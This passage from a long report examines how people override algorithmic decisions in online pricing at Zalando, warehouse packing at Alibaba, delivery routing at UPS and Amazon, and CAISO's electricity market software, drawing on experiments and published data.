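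Once the blocking began, discounts on the affected products varied more from country to country. The managers' uniform discounts had been replacing prices fitted to each market. The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from this uniformity and how much from discounts that were too deep.

### Blocking every override

The second experiment covered the whole range, around 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. Zalando blocked every override in the treated groups, whatever its score. The table shows the effect of blocking in both experiments. An asterisk marks a result not significantly different from zero.

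| Products | Prices | Items sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-scoring overrides | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all products | −0.3% | −5.5% | −3.7%* | −3.6%* |
| Second experiment: all overridden products | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13%* |
| Second experiment: lower-scoring half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10%* |
| Second experiment: higher-scoring half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

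Blocking all overrides reduced profit on the products concerned by an estimated 13%, with a plausible range from a 29% loss to a 4% gain. This effect was not statistically significant. Zalando would probably have lost money by banning overrides, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

Blocking the higher-scoring half of the overrides clearly reduced profit. Prices rose by about the same amount in both halves, so the good overrides were not just smaller discounts. In the higher-scoring half, blocking halved the number of items sold, so the managers seem to have chosen products whose sales responded strongly to a lower price.

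The estimates also give a rough idea of what a filter would be worth. If the overridden products earn €100 with every override in place, they would earn about €87 with all overrides blocked and about €105 with only the lower-scoring half blocked. These products earned 7% of Zalando's profit in the period studied. At that share, a 5% gain on them would add about 0.3% to total profit, and the true gain could easily be zero. Most of the benefit comes from letting the good overrides through, which Zalando was already doing.

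The estimated harm from low-scoring overrides also differed between the two experiments. Huelden and colleagues chose the lower half in the same way both times, but blocking it raised profit by 237% in one experiment and by an uncertain 10% in the other. They suggest that the second experiment included too few products with these overrides to detect the effect. Another reason may be that the managers' discounts were much deeper in the first experiment, as the larger rise in prices suggests. A company that used only one of these fortnights to decide how many overrides to block could badly misjudge the effect in the next.

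### What two weeks of profit leave out

A two-week profit figure leaves out what unsold stock will later earn or lose. Suppose Zalando has 100 pairs of boots. With the manager's discount, it sells 60 pairs in two weeks at a profit of €10 each, or €600. With the override blocked, it sells 21 pairs at €30 each, or €630, so blocking appears €30 better. But blocking also leaves 79 pairs unsold instead of 40. If each leftover pair later earns €5, blocking is better by €225. If winter ends and each leftover pair loses €5, the discount is better by €165.

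The experiments are therefore most likely to undervalue overrides that clear excess stock before its value falls. Zalando's managers told Huelden and colleagues that they often stepped in because of overstocking. For products with months left to sell, the experiments may instead understate the harm of a deep discount.

Zalando wants revenue as well as profit, since its optimizer works to a revenue target. Blocking every override cut revenue on the affected products by 38%. A manager under pressure to meet the target might reasonably give up some profit to keep that revenue. The experiments show how much profit Zalando would lose this way, but not whether the revenue was worth it.

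Another omission is the effect of overrides on later forecasts. In the research summarized by CRA, a person and an algorithm together can outperform either alone if the person's judgment differs enough to teach the algorithm something without being badly biased. Early overrides are valuable because the algorithm learns from them, and later ones mainly when they correct its mistakes. At Zalando, an override beyond the guardrails can produce sales data at a price the algorithm would never have tried. If the company blocked all such overrides, its forecasts for those prices might slowly get worse.

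Using the score as a filter has a further problem, because the score comes from the forecasts that the manager disagrees with. Suppose a manager knows that a well-known singer will wear a brand of boots on television on Saturday, and cuts the price of the boots slightly to win new customers. The forecasts do not account for the singer's appearance, so they predict few extra sales and the override gets a low score. A filter would block it, even though this kind of knowledge justifies having a manager.

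The experiments answer part of this objection, because Huelden and colleagues checked the scores against real sales. If the forecasts had missed everything that made overrides work, the higher-scoring overrides would have done no better than the others. But a score can be right on average and still wrong about a minority of overrides, and each half contained many thousands of product-country pairs. The experiments also compared only broad groups, so they do not show where to draw the line between blocking and allowing an override.

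### Later evidence on pricing

No one appears to have repeated the blocking experiments. In May 2026 the economics index IDEAS still listed the study by Huelden and colleagues as a discussion paper. Two experiments at other companies are relevant to parts of it.

A pharmacy chain gave its store managers the authority to set prices. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that the managers began to use this authority after two months and tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs, which led to significant losses of sales and revenue. The losses were largest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition. Because these managers charged too much, while Zalando's cut prices too far, human pricing has no single bias that a company could correct for. In a related laboratory experiment, participants raised prices more when they had to click to see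 information about demand, which fits Zara's experience that screen design affects what managers do.

For *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (2023), Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with a company that sells aluminum to other businesses. They modeled each salesperson's past pricing and showed that person the model's price in real time. Profit rose, although the model lacked whatever the salesperson knew about the customer. As with the supermarket managers' orders, the gain came from consistency, as Bowman's theory would predict.

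Zalando has since changed how it prices its sales events, such as Black Friday, which take up about 35% of the year. The older software worked in weekly steps, which was too slow for these events, so managers changed many of its discounts by hand, mostly to reach a target average discount. The new system forecasts demand for each day. In 23 experiments in 12 countries during 2023 and 2024, it earned about 6% more profit (plausible range 0.8% to 11%) than the mixture of software and manual changes, with no significant change in revenue. Because the new system also had better forecasts, it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the manual changes.

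The system also differs in how it balances revenue against profit. For each product, it chooses the discount that maximizes *L* + *αR*, where *R* is revenue during the event and *L* is long-term profit, including an estimated value for each item left in stock. The weight *α* sets how much long-term profit the company will give up for revenue now. If *α* is 0.2, the system will accept up to €20 less long-term profit for an extra €100 of revenue. It calculates complete sets of prices for several values of *α*, and managers compare the expected results and choose one.

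Managers used to express a preference for revenue by changing thousands of prices. That preference is now a single number in the objective, which also includes a value for leftover boots. The optimizer still prices each article separately, so it does not account for a discount on one pair of boots drawing customers away from a similar pair. It also does not fully handle vouchers and has trouble with articles that have hardly sold before. Managers can still step in when something unforeseen happens, as in the 2020 pandemic.

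## Warehouse packers and delivery drivers who depart from computed instructions

Warehouse packers and delivery drivers get an instruction for every package and have to carry it out by hand, whereas a category manager at Zalando chooses which prices to change. Some overrides therefore happen because the instruction is impossible or too awkward to follow.

### Which box to use

At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells warehouse workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order. Computer scientists call this bin packing, and conventional programs for it are designed to leave as little empty space in the box as possible.

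Suppose an order contains two flat items of 20 × 20 × 5 cm and a third item of 20 × 10 × 10 cm. They fit into a box of 31 × 21 × 11 cm and fill 84% of it, but only if the worker stacks the flat items at one end and lays the third across the other end. A worker who starts by laying the third item lengthwise has no room for either flat item and has to start over. The items fit easily into a box of 40 × 30 × 15 cm but fill only a third of it.

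Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that Alibaba's workers departed from the software's instructions on 5.8% of packages. According to an earlier abstract of the study (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022), the workers typically switched to a larger box, which took more time and material.

Sun and colleagues trace the departures to two causes. In an information deviation, the worker finds a better solution by knowing something the software does not. The worker may see that a jacket folds much smaller than its listed size, or that a teapot's spout will keep the box from closing. In a complexity deviation, the worker dislikes the prescribed packing, cannot manage it or chooses not to follow it exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from one researcher's university,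 gives orders with many items or unusual shapes as examples.

The box that the worker used is only a partial clue to why the worker departed from the instruction. A smaller box than the software prescribed means that the worker found a better packing. A larger one could mean that the items did not fit or that the worker gave up. A researcher can look for patterns across many orders, as Van Donselaar and colleagues did with supermarket managers. Frequent switches on soft or badly measured items suggest that workers knew something the software did not, while switches that increase with the number of items suggest that complexity was the cause. The second pattern is ambiguous, however, because an order with more items is also more likely to include a wrong measurement.

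A complexity deviation can be a reasonable choice rather than laziness. The software's objective counts empty space in the box but not the seconds a worker spends arranging items, much as the supermarket system left out the cost of stacking shelves. If the tight packing takes 20 seconds longer and labor costs €18 an hour, the extra time costs 10 cents, so a larger box that costs 6 cents more would be the better choice. But workers at Alibaba lost time when they switched boxes, probably because many first tried the prescribed box and then had to fetch another.

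### Predicting the switch

That suggests prescribing the larger box from the start. Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for these "targeted packages" in advance. They tested this by randomly assigning orders to the new algorithm or Alibaba's existing one. The experiment ran from August 27 to September 9, 2018, and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to Van Mieghem and colleagues.

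Workers switched 23.8% of targeted packages to a larger box, down from 29.5%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved was worth more than the extra cardboard.

A small difference in the cost of boxes can decide whether the time saved is worth the extra cardboard, because workers had not been switching most of the targeted packages to a larger box. Suppose the software prescribes a larger box for 1,000 such packages, and each takes a minute to pack. Saving 4.5% of the time frees 45 minutes, worth €13.50 at €18 an hour. If the larger boxes cost 1 cent more each, the company gains €3.50, but if they cost 2 cents more, it loses €6.50.

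The experiment measured the value of anticipating overrides, not the value of the overrides themselves. Alibaba could not have run a randomized test that blocked all overrides, as Zalando did, because some items do not fit the prescribed box.

The algorithm also predicts a switch without recording why it happens. If the teapot's listed size is wrong, a larger box gets around the error for that order, but correcting the listing would fix the instructions for every order that includes a teapot. A company that wants workers' knowledge in its model therefore still has to ask why they switched, at least for the items that cause most of the trouble.

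### Why drivers leave the shortest route

A delivery driver faces the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the quickest way to visit a set of places once each and return. Routes in data that Amazon released in 2021 averaged 148 stops. Computers handle this size well. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) report that their program came within 0.004% of the quickest possible time, on average, after one second on a laptop.

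On 1,107 routes that Amazon rated highly and on which every delivery succeeded, the drivers' order of stops implied an average travel time of 12,250 seconds, 12.9% (about 23 minutes) longer than the 10,853 seconds for the quickest order.

In its announcement of the data, quoted by Cook and colleagues, Amazon explains that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together. Suppose two shops face each other across a busy road and the van needs four minutes to drive from one to the other. A driver who finds a parking space can walk across in one minute. The quickest computed route may put the shops an hour apart, because the software uses driving times between all stops.

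Drivers also depart from computed routes because of problems with the map. *Mistakes to look for in Orion*, an undated web page apparently written by a driver for the American parcel company UPS, describes computed paths over private roads with locked gates and over roads that were never built. A map can also be missing a one-way sign. Customers' hours are another reason, since a shop may not open until ten. At the delivery company in *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026), drivers choose their own order of stops and are supposed to call customers before each attempt, so a driver can learn at noon that someone will be home only after four.

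The 23 extra minutes of travel do not mean the drivers were wrong. Across the routes Amazon released for training models, drivers spent about 3.6 hours a day traveling between stops and 4.5 hours at them. If the drivers' order of stops cut the time at the stops by about 9%, through easier parking or less searching in the van, it would make up for the extra travel. The data can't be used to check whether it did, because Amazon's figure for the time at each stop is a planned time that does not depend on the route.

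### How UPS rewrote its routing software

UPS tried to use a shortest-route program and learned what it left out. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017) describe the history of ORION, the program that now gives the company's American drivers their order of stops. They worked for UPS and wrote the paper for an operations research award.

Since the 1970s, UPS engineers had drawn a base route for each small area, a continuous path through all its streets with a morning half and an afternoon half. Each base route held enough work for three to five vans, and each van took a stretch of both halves. Loaders shelved packages in each van in roughly the order of the base route, and drivers roughly followed it. UPS taught drivers to adjust the route because on any given day some streets had no deliveries and some packages had deadlines.

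The first version of ORION ignored the base route. It looked for the cheapest order of stops that met the deadlines, and it saved money in laboratory tests. A team then followed its routes in a car, simulating each delivery, and after several months concluded that drivers could not use them. UPS stopped the tests and allowed 12 months to prove the idea or abandon it.

One problem was that the computed delivery order changed completely from day to day. Packages were no longer shelved in delivery order, so drivers would have to search for them. A regular pattern had also let drivers avoid a school when the children were leaving. Business customers expected early deliveries and end-of-day pickups, but the software sometimes scheduled their deliveries for the end of the day too. The map also showed some customers in the wrong place.

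Holland and colleagues credit these discoveries to the test team and do not mention formal objections from drivers. The team could not look up what drivers knew, because "few rules were in place to define what constituted a good route". Its members agreed that routes needed some consistency but could not define it, and for a while they made no progress. They then spent months building routes by hand for one driver's territory, using several days of real deliveries, and concluded that ORION had to account for the base route.

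They did this by giving each customer a range of positions on the route. Suppose a driver who strictly followed the base route would have reached a bakery third on some past days and tenth on others. Its range is then three to ten. If today's cheapest route puts the bakery fourteenth, it is four places late. At a penalty of 50 cents a place, the optimizer adds $2 to the cost of that route and chooses it only if it saves more than $2 elsewhere. Planners can change the ranges, for example at Christmas, when a full van makes it more important to follow the order of the shelves.

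The ORION team also added a penalty for dangerous trips between customers that required a left turn or a zigzag across a busy road. UPS had already trained drivers to deliver along one side of a busy road and then the other, and everyone followed this safety rule, but the company had left it out of the optimizer.

UPS drivers had been adjusting the base route by judgment, but the adjustments made by ORION, the company's routing software, were better on average. ORION saved money mostly by avoiding second visits to the same neighborhood, and it cut 30 miles from one route. After ten months of work, the ORION team took the vice president of industrial engineering on a simulated delivery run. Halfway through, he asked whether UPS had been telling its drivers to do the wrong thing for years and rewarding them for it.

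UPS estimated that ORION cost $295 million to develop and introduce and would save $300 million to $400 million a year. A finance group outside the project verified the savings. But the savings were measured by comparing each delivery center's performance before and after ORION, and before a center could start, it had to check its base routes and update its records of how long tasks take. Staff also corrected the maps and trained the drivers. Some of the gain may therefore come from better data and planning rather than the optimizer.

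Preparing the data was a large part of the work of putting local knowledge into the software. One route initially took an estimated 17 days to prepare, which made the project hard to justify, and the team reduced this to six. At six days each, 55,000 routes take 330,000 working days, or about 1,300 years of one person's work.

### What drivers still know

UPS tested its route-optimization software, ORION, at 11 sites between 2008 and 2011. It challenged senior drivers to beat the software, and some succeeded, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Debuts Route-Optimization Software Orion*. Holland and colleagues write that some drivers still do better than ORION, either because the data are faulty or because a person can use judgment where a computer cannot. They also say ORION misses things a person would easily notice.

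UPS gave people in the field ways to correct ORION. On routes with heavy traffic, a planner can tell it to aim for an earlier arrival than the deadline. A user who does not understand a route can press a key to send it, with a question, to the operations research group. The group has used these messages to find errors in the data and improve the algorithm. UPS also used GPS records of each delivery's position and each van's path to correct its maps. AJOT's *UPS deploys purpose built navigation for UPS service personnel* describes a later addition, UPSNav, which gives directions to loading docks and other preferred delivery points.

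Some local knowledge depends on particular people and can go out of date, unlike the location of a loading dock. The driver's web page discusses customers who accept their personal packages at work as a favor to the driver. If someone has moved such a customer's map position to the workplace, the page advises moving it back to the real address, because the customer may change jobs or stop wanting packages there, and a relief driver may not know the customer. A position left at the workplace can send a later driver to the wrong door.

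### Amazon's contest to imitate drivers

UPS engineers worked out rules by hand and tested them on the road. In 2021 Amazon asked outsiders to infer such rules from past routes. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 9,184 routes that Amazon's drivers completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. For each stop, they include the approximate location, the packages, any delivery deadline and the travel time to every other stop on the route. They also include the order in which the driver visited the stops.

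Amazon rated each route high, medium or low in quality, based on productivity, customer satisfaction and the driver's experience. Contestants learned from 6,112 routes, then predicted the order of stops on another 3,072, all rated high. Their scores depended on how closely they matched the driver's order, so a faster route that differed from the driver's scored worse.

The score multiplies two measures of how far the predicted order is from the real one and scales the result, so an exact match gets 0. The first measure uses only the positions of the stops in the two sequences. The second is based on the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, and it penalizes swapping two distant stops more than swapping two neighbors. Routes in random order score about 0.92, and the quickest possible routes score 0.070.

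Cook, Held and Helsgaun won the $100,000 first prize. They started from the quickest route and added constraints that made it look more like a driver's. The most obvious pattern was that drivers tended to finish one zone, a small planning area that Amazon assigns to stops, before starting the next. A route passes through about 20 zones with seven stops each. Forcing the program to finish each zone first made its routes 3.5% longer but improved the score from 0.070 to 0.049.

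Drivers also visited the zones in a preferred order. To predict it, the program looks for the past route from the same depot that shares the most zones with today's, giving extra weight to higher-quality routes. It then copies that route's zone order as a set of rules.

Suppose the most similar past route went through Harbor, Market, Station, Market again, Hill and Park. Because the driver returned to Market, the program treats Market and Station as one block with no fixed order inside it, so the sequence becomes Harbor, the block, Hill and Park. Today's route covers Harbor, Station, Hill and Mill. The program drops Park, which has no deliveries today, and gets two rules, Harbor before Station and Station before Hill. It has no rule for Mill because the earlier driver did not go there.

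When the program compares finished routes, it adds 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, to a route's travel time for each rule of this kind that the route breaks. If the quickest order, Hill, Mill, Station, Harbor, takes 100 minutes but breaks both rules, it counts as 150 minutes. The order Harbor, Station, Mill, Hill takes 110 minutes and breaks neither, so the program ranks it higher. Cook and colleagues chose the size of these penalties instead of fitting it to the data.

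They found more rules in the zones' labels. A driver who went through zones A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D would often continue with A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, going up one row and down the next. The scores on the 1,107 test routes improved as follows:

| Rules | Score |
|---|---|
| None (quickest route) | 0.070 |
| Finish each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| Same, plus zone order from one past route | 0.033 |
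| Same, plus patterns in the zone labels | 0.020 |
| Finish each zone, in the order the driver really used | 0.005 |

No program could use the last row to plan a route, since it requires knowing the driver's choice beforehand. On the contest's hidden routes, the winning entry scored 0.0248, and the next two scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. The winning program took 109 seconds to extract what it needed from the past routes, although the rules allowed 12 hours.

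### Whose habits the program copied

Given the real order of the zones, the program makes hardly any error. The score therefore reflects mainly the broad path through a district and depends little on parking spaces, gates and awkward corners, Amazon's own examples of what drivers know. Cook and colleagues could not extract rules about single stops or streets, because few stops or streets appeared more than once in the data. Amazon has many more routes than it released and could probably learn such rules where drivers return to the same streets.

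Even the broad path may not come from the drivers. Amazon gave them computed routes, which they then adjusted, but it did not publish the computed versions. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much their program recovered the drivers' behavior and how much it recovered Amazon's planning. The University of Waterloo, where Cook works, calls the zone labels "sort zone IDs" on its page about the data, which suggests that the zones follow the way Amazon's warehouses sort packages. If so, a driver who finishes one zone at a time may just be emptying one bag after another.

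Researchers could separate the two if Amazon also published the computed routes. Without them, nobody can even calculate the drivers' adherence.

A program that imitates drivers also copies their mistakes. On the 1,107 routes, the drivers missed the delivery deadline 647 times, almost as often as a program that ignored deadlines. Cook and colleagues could remove every late delivery by adding a penalty for lateness, but adding it to their best set of rules worsened the score from 0.0199 to 0.0215, so they left it out. That was the right choice in a contest to resemble drivers. A delivery company would want the penalty, because a customer who paid for delivery before noon gains nothing from a route that resembles an experienced driver's.

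Taking the order from a single past route adds another risk. The earlier driver may have gone to Harbor first only because one customer there had an early deadline that day, and the rule would repeat the detour for as long as that route remained the closest match. Combining several past routes should reveal such one-off detours, but when Cook and colleagues tried it, the score did not improve.

### Learning costs and rules together

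Copying the order in which drivers make their stops cannot show what they were trading off. Researchers have more recently tried to estimate those trade-offs with inverse optimization, which finds the weights on factors such as time and zone crossings that would make past decisions the best ones. Suppose a driver takes a 52-minute route when a 48-minute one was available, and the shorter route crosses between groups of zones one more time. If the driver chose sensibly, avoiding a crossing is worth at least four minutes. If the driver accepts an extra crossing on another day to save nine minutes, avoiding one is worth at most nine. More routes narrow the range further, and when no single value fits them all, researchers look for the one that makes the drivers' choices least wasteful.

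Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, applied this to the Amazon data. They listed candidate rules, each of which rewards a driver for staying within a group of zones whose labels share certain parts. They estimated the size of each reward, then refined the cost of traveling between each pair of zones.

Routes based on distance alone scored 0.0632. Adding two grouping rules lowered the score to 0.0573, and learning the travel costs as well lowered it to 0.0533. Learning the costs without the rules lowered it only to about 0.057. The predicted routes crossed between the larger groups 24% to 32% more often than the drivers did without the rules, and about as often as the drivers with them.

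The contest winner's score of 0.0248 is much better, but its program mostly repeats an order. The newer model estimates how much each habit is worth, so a manager can check whether the reason for a six-minute reward for finishing a group of zones still holds. If the company stops sorting packages by zone, someone can set the reward to zero.

The method can only estimate the value of rules that someone has put on the list. Holani and colleagues show this with an invented production planner who maximizes total return but never makes more than five products at one factory. When the list included rules about the number of products, the method recovered both the objective and the limit almost exactly. Without those rules, it missed the limit and gave equal weight to three possible objectives, although the planner cared about only one.

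### A road closed this morning

Rules from past routes work well for lasting facts, such as a shop that always opens late or a street that is always hard to cross. If the road to Harbor closed an hour ago, the rules in the example still send the driver there first. The closure is temporary, like the facts factory schedulers work with, and a routing program can use it only if the information arrives while the van is out. In January 2020 UPS announced that ORION would recalculate routes during the day as traffic, pickups and delivery orders changed. That covers a closure once it appears in the traffic data, but a driver who sees a fallen tree before anyone has reported it still has to turn around without help.

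*Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) addresses a different gap, where a computed route looks passable but is bad in practice. The study surveyed twenty delivery riders in and around Bengaluru about the problems they met. It turned some of their answers into questions for a language model, which checks whether each leg of a computed route crosses water or a railway line, or passes through a pedestrian area, a park or a forest.

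Putting the riders' knowledge into the system as plain questions takes far less work than the six days UPS needed for each route. Because the questions are the same for every route, they can flag a railway line but not a particular crossing that stays shut for twenty minutes around six o'clock. A language model that lacks information about a railway line will also approve a leg that crosses it.

Software that learns from records also depends on people entering them accurately. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* is about misconduct by delivery drivers. At the company it describes, drivers record whether each delivery attempt succeeded, and undelivered packages go back to the delivery center for another try. Suppose a driver who is running late on Fridays skips the last few addresses and records that nobody was home. A program trained on those records would predict that these customers are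 out on Friday evenings and stop scheduling deliveries then. Recording the driver's position at failed attempts, as UPS's handheld devices do at each delivery, would expose some of these false entries.

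## Grid operators who correct the electricity market software in California

Mistakes by the software behind an electricity market can put supply and demand out of balance across a whole region within minutes, so control room engineers have to correct them as they happen.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), a nonprofit company, runs the grid in most of California and the market where power plants and batteries sell electricity. Its Department of Market Monitoring independently reviews that market and counts operators' corrections to the software each year, most recently in the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026).

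### Finding the cheapest plants the network can use

Suppose a city needs 1,000 megawatts (MW) for the next hour. Solar farms offer 400 MW for free, gas plant A offers 500 MW at $30 per megawatt-hour, and gas plant B offers 400 MW at $50. The optimizer minimizes total cost while matching supply to forecast demand. It takes all the solar power, all of A's and 100 MW from B, for a total of $20,000. But if A's power reaches the city over a line that can carry only 300 MW, the optimizer takes 300 MW from each gas plant, and the total rises to $24,000. One more megawatt-hour would then cost $50 in the city but only $30 at A's end of the line, so the market sets a separate price for each place.

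Other constraints reflect the physical limits of power plants and batteries. A gas plant may take hours to start, cannot run steadily below a certain output, and can change its output only at a limited rate. A plant that gains 10 MW a minute can add at most 50 MW in five minutes. A battery can deliver only the energy it has stored. The software therefore solves for several periods at once, and may start raising a slow plant's output well before an evening peak.

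CAISO runs the calculation many times. A day-ahead run sets most schedules, and a follow-up step reserves more plants if the schedules fall short of CAISO's own demand forecast. On the day, an hour-ahead run and a 15-minute market update the schedules and can start or stop plants. A 5-minute market then sets each plant's output.

An error in the model will usually recur in the next run five minutes later, and repairing the model takes far longer. Because of a fault, the 5-minute software may have needlessly capped some suppliers' offers from March 2021 until September 2025, according to CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (January 2026). Federal regulators must also approve changes to the market's rules.

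### Raising the forecast

Operators make their largest corrections to an input, the demand forecast. They enter a number of megawatts, and the software adds it to the forecast. CAISO calls this imbalance conformance, or load conformance.

Operators adjust the demand forecast partly to correct errors. If power plants are together delivering 200 MW less than their instructions, an operator can add 200 MW to the forecast, and the next run of the software will schedule that much more generation.

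Operators also raise the demand forecast to hold spare capacity. In the evening, solar output falls while household demand rises, so other plants must raise their output quickly. Suppose CAISO expects demand of 30,000 MW at seven o'clock. If the operator adds 1,400 MW in the 15-minute market, the software gets enough plants ready to supply 31,400 MW. If the operator then adds only 430 MW in the 5-minute market, the software dispatches those plants to produce 30,430 MW. The other 970 MW is available if solar output falls faster than expected or a plant fails.

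Those were the average adjustments in 2025 for the hour ending at seven in the evening. CAISO's monitor does not split them by purpose, but the gap between them strongly suggests that most of the difference was a reserve. Demand at seven o'clock is the same in both markets, so operators who thought the forecast was 1,400 MW too low would have raised it by about that much in both. The retail planners who entered 550 units when they expected to sell 500 were doing much the same thing.

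Operators' adjustments to the forecast grew sharply in 2017. The evening peak in these adjustments was about 400 MW lower in 2025 than in the two previous years, but the largest average morning adjustment rose from about 70 MW to 770 MW. California's pattern is unusual, since operators in most neighboring areas that use the same real-time market adjust the 5-minute forecast more than the 15-minute one. Some of California's adjustments do look like corrections. On March 14 and 15, operators added 2,500 MW or more around midday, when solar output was unusually low and some plants were departing from their schedules.

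CAISO was already making these adjustments when federal regulators approved market rules that describe them, according to RTO Insider's *FERC OKs CAISO ‘Load Conformance’ Practices*.

### Ordering a plant to run

Operators can also tell a particular plant to start, keep running or change its output, whatever the software has computed. CAISO calls this an exceptional dispatch. In 2025, energy from exceptional dispatches equaled 0.41% of demand, up from 0.34% in 2024.

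Only some of that energy went against the software's recommendation. About 28% came from plants whose offers were below the market price, so the software would probably have chosen them anyway. Another 59% came from plants that operators had started, or kept on, at their lowest stable output. The remaining 13% was extra output offered above the market price, which is the clearest case of an override.

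CAISO says in a monthly market report that it issues these orders mainly to manage "constraints that are not modeled in the market software". Operators log a reason for every order. In the February that the report covers, voltage support accounted for 71.7% of the volume, reliability assessments for 16.6% and planned transmission outages for 4.5%.

Voltage has to stay within a narrow range everywhere on the grid, and power plants help control it by supplying or absorbing reactive power. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so a plant 300 miles away is little use. If the cheapest plants are all far from a city, the operator may have to run an expensive one nearby. The day-ahead optimizer accounts for megawatts but does not directly include the voltage requirement, so it would leave the nearby plant off.

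In 2025, voltage support was a major reason operators started plants, especially from April to September. The most common reason for extra output above the market price was unit testing. A new plant has to run tests before its owner can sell power commercially, and it has no offers in the market during those tests, so the software cannot choose it. Energy in this category doubled as more new plants came into service.

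### What the reasons reveal

Most of these overrides enforce requirements that engineers have already written down but the market software lacks, such as test dates, planned outage schedules and the voltage limits in operating procedures. The software also lacks the environmental restrictions on some plants in the Sacramento Delta. Similarly, UPS's optimizer once lacked the company's rule against dangerous left turns.

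Operators sometimes correct the software's model of the network in the same way. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 MW, and the software calculates a flow of 950 MW when the meters show 1,010 MW. The operator can lower the limit in the software to 940 MW, which should keep the real flow near 1,000 MW. CAISO describes such differences between calculated and metered flows as measurable and often predictable, so a better network model could remove some of them.

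An adjustment for uncertainty is harder to replace because there is no written limit to copy into the model. When an operator holds back 970 MW in case the evening goes badly, someone has to estimate how badly it might go and decide how much protection is worth paying for. The closest reason in the exceptional dispatch log is "ramping capacity", meaning plants that can raise their output quickly.

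The log is more useful than the notes fields that demand planners filled in haphazardly, because every order needs an entry and the entry affects what the plant earns. If an operator gives certain reasons for ordering extra output, CAISO replaces an unusually high offer with an estimate of the plant's costs. But the categories are so broad that an engineer who reads "voltage support" learns which kind of constraint is missing, but not where it applies or how tight it should be. No label can show that the order was necessary.

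Adding the missing constraint can also make the software too slow. Voltage depends on power flows in a nonlinear way, which makes it much harder to optimize than megawatts alone. Even simpler constraints can take too long to compute. On June 4, 2024, CAISO added constraints to one of its reserve calculations to protect the network against the loss of a line. It removed them on June 12 because the calculation was taking too long.

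### Blocking an instruction

Sometimes the operator only has to stop the software. Before an instruction to start a plant, shut it down or change its operating mode takes effect, an operator can block it. CAISO's monitor gives three kinds of cause:

- Bad data, as when a faulty meter makes the software try to start or stop a plant for no reason.
- Limits in the software, which has trouble with pumped storage, for example, because it does not include everything about how these plants work.
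- Failures in the systems that pass information between the market's programs.

Operators in CAISO's own area blocked 12% more of these instructions in 2025 than in 2024. Shutdowns made up 63% of the blocked instructions, down from 76%. Operators probably block so many shutdowns partly because the real-time software plans only a short way ahead, so it may stop a plant that they expect to need in the evening.

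An operator who briefly blocks a plant's shutdown can unintentionally keep it running for hours. Suppose a plant is scheduled to run until 10:00 and again from 18:00, and must stay off for at least eight hours between runs. If the operator blocks the 10:00 shutdown for 15 minutes to think it over, the plant can't be off for eight hours before 18:00, so it has to run all day. At a loss of $2,000 an hour, the delay costs $16,000.

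In January 2026 CAISO proposed that, in this case, the software treat the shutdown as final and show the operator a code explaining why. The code could prevent mistakes by operators who know the grid well but cannot remember every plant's rest time. An operator who still wanted the plant would have to issue an exceptional dispatch.

Operators can also throw out the entire result of a 5-minute run, including its prices. CAISO introduced this option in 2011 because market participants and its own staff worried about sending out prices they knew were wrong. The number of rejected runs rose by about a third in 2025. The software can also reject a result automatically, for example if demand appears to drop by half in five minutes. This check catches only gross errors, so a person still has to notice when a faulty meter misstates a plant's output by a plausible amount.

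### What the corrections cost

The most visible cost is what CAISO pays outside the market to make up the difference when a plant that runs on an operator's order does not earn enough to cover its offer. These payments came to about $8.4 million in 2025, slightly less than the year before and about 0.1% of the $8.45 billion total cost of wholesale power.

That sum leaves out the effect on prices. An inflated forecast makes the software accept more expensive offers, which raises the 15-minute price above the 5-minute price. Suppose a supplier sells 100 megawatt-hours in the 15-minute market at $60. The 5-minute market, with its smaller adjustment, dispatches only 40 of them, at a price of $50. The supplier buys back the other 60 at $50 and keeps $600 for power it never produced. The actual gap in 2025 was modest, with the 15-minute price only slightly higher in the hours of greatest need,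 according to Kurlinski's (2026) slides on the annual report.

When an operator orders a particular plant to run, its owner may be able to overcharge. If only one plant can support the voltage in a valley, for example, its owner has no competitor. The plant may cost $45 per megawatt-hour to run, but if the owner offers $400, CAISO has to pay $400 unless a rule prevents it. CAISO therefore caps start-up offers at 25% above estimated cost, and it cuts high offers for extra output when the reason logged for the order suggests a lack of competition. In 2025, the volume of extra output offered above the market price rose by about 175% where the second rule applied and fell by about half where it did not. Elsewhere in the western real-time market, plants that run on manual orders get only the market price, so their owners cannot profit in this way.

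These figures don't show whether the corrections were worth making. CAISO could rerun the software without an adjustment to see what prices would have been, but it cannot observe the power cuts that an adjustment prevented.

### What CAISO has built into the software

In 2016, CAISO first tried to replace manual reserves with the flexible ramping product, which pays plants and batteries to keep room to change their output. The product has not done what CAISO hoped. In 2025, the 15-minute price for upward capacity was above zero in only about 0.4% of periods for areas that had passed a test of their own supply. A price of zero means the spare capacity was there anyway, so the product hardly changed which plants ran.

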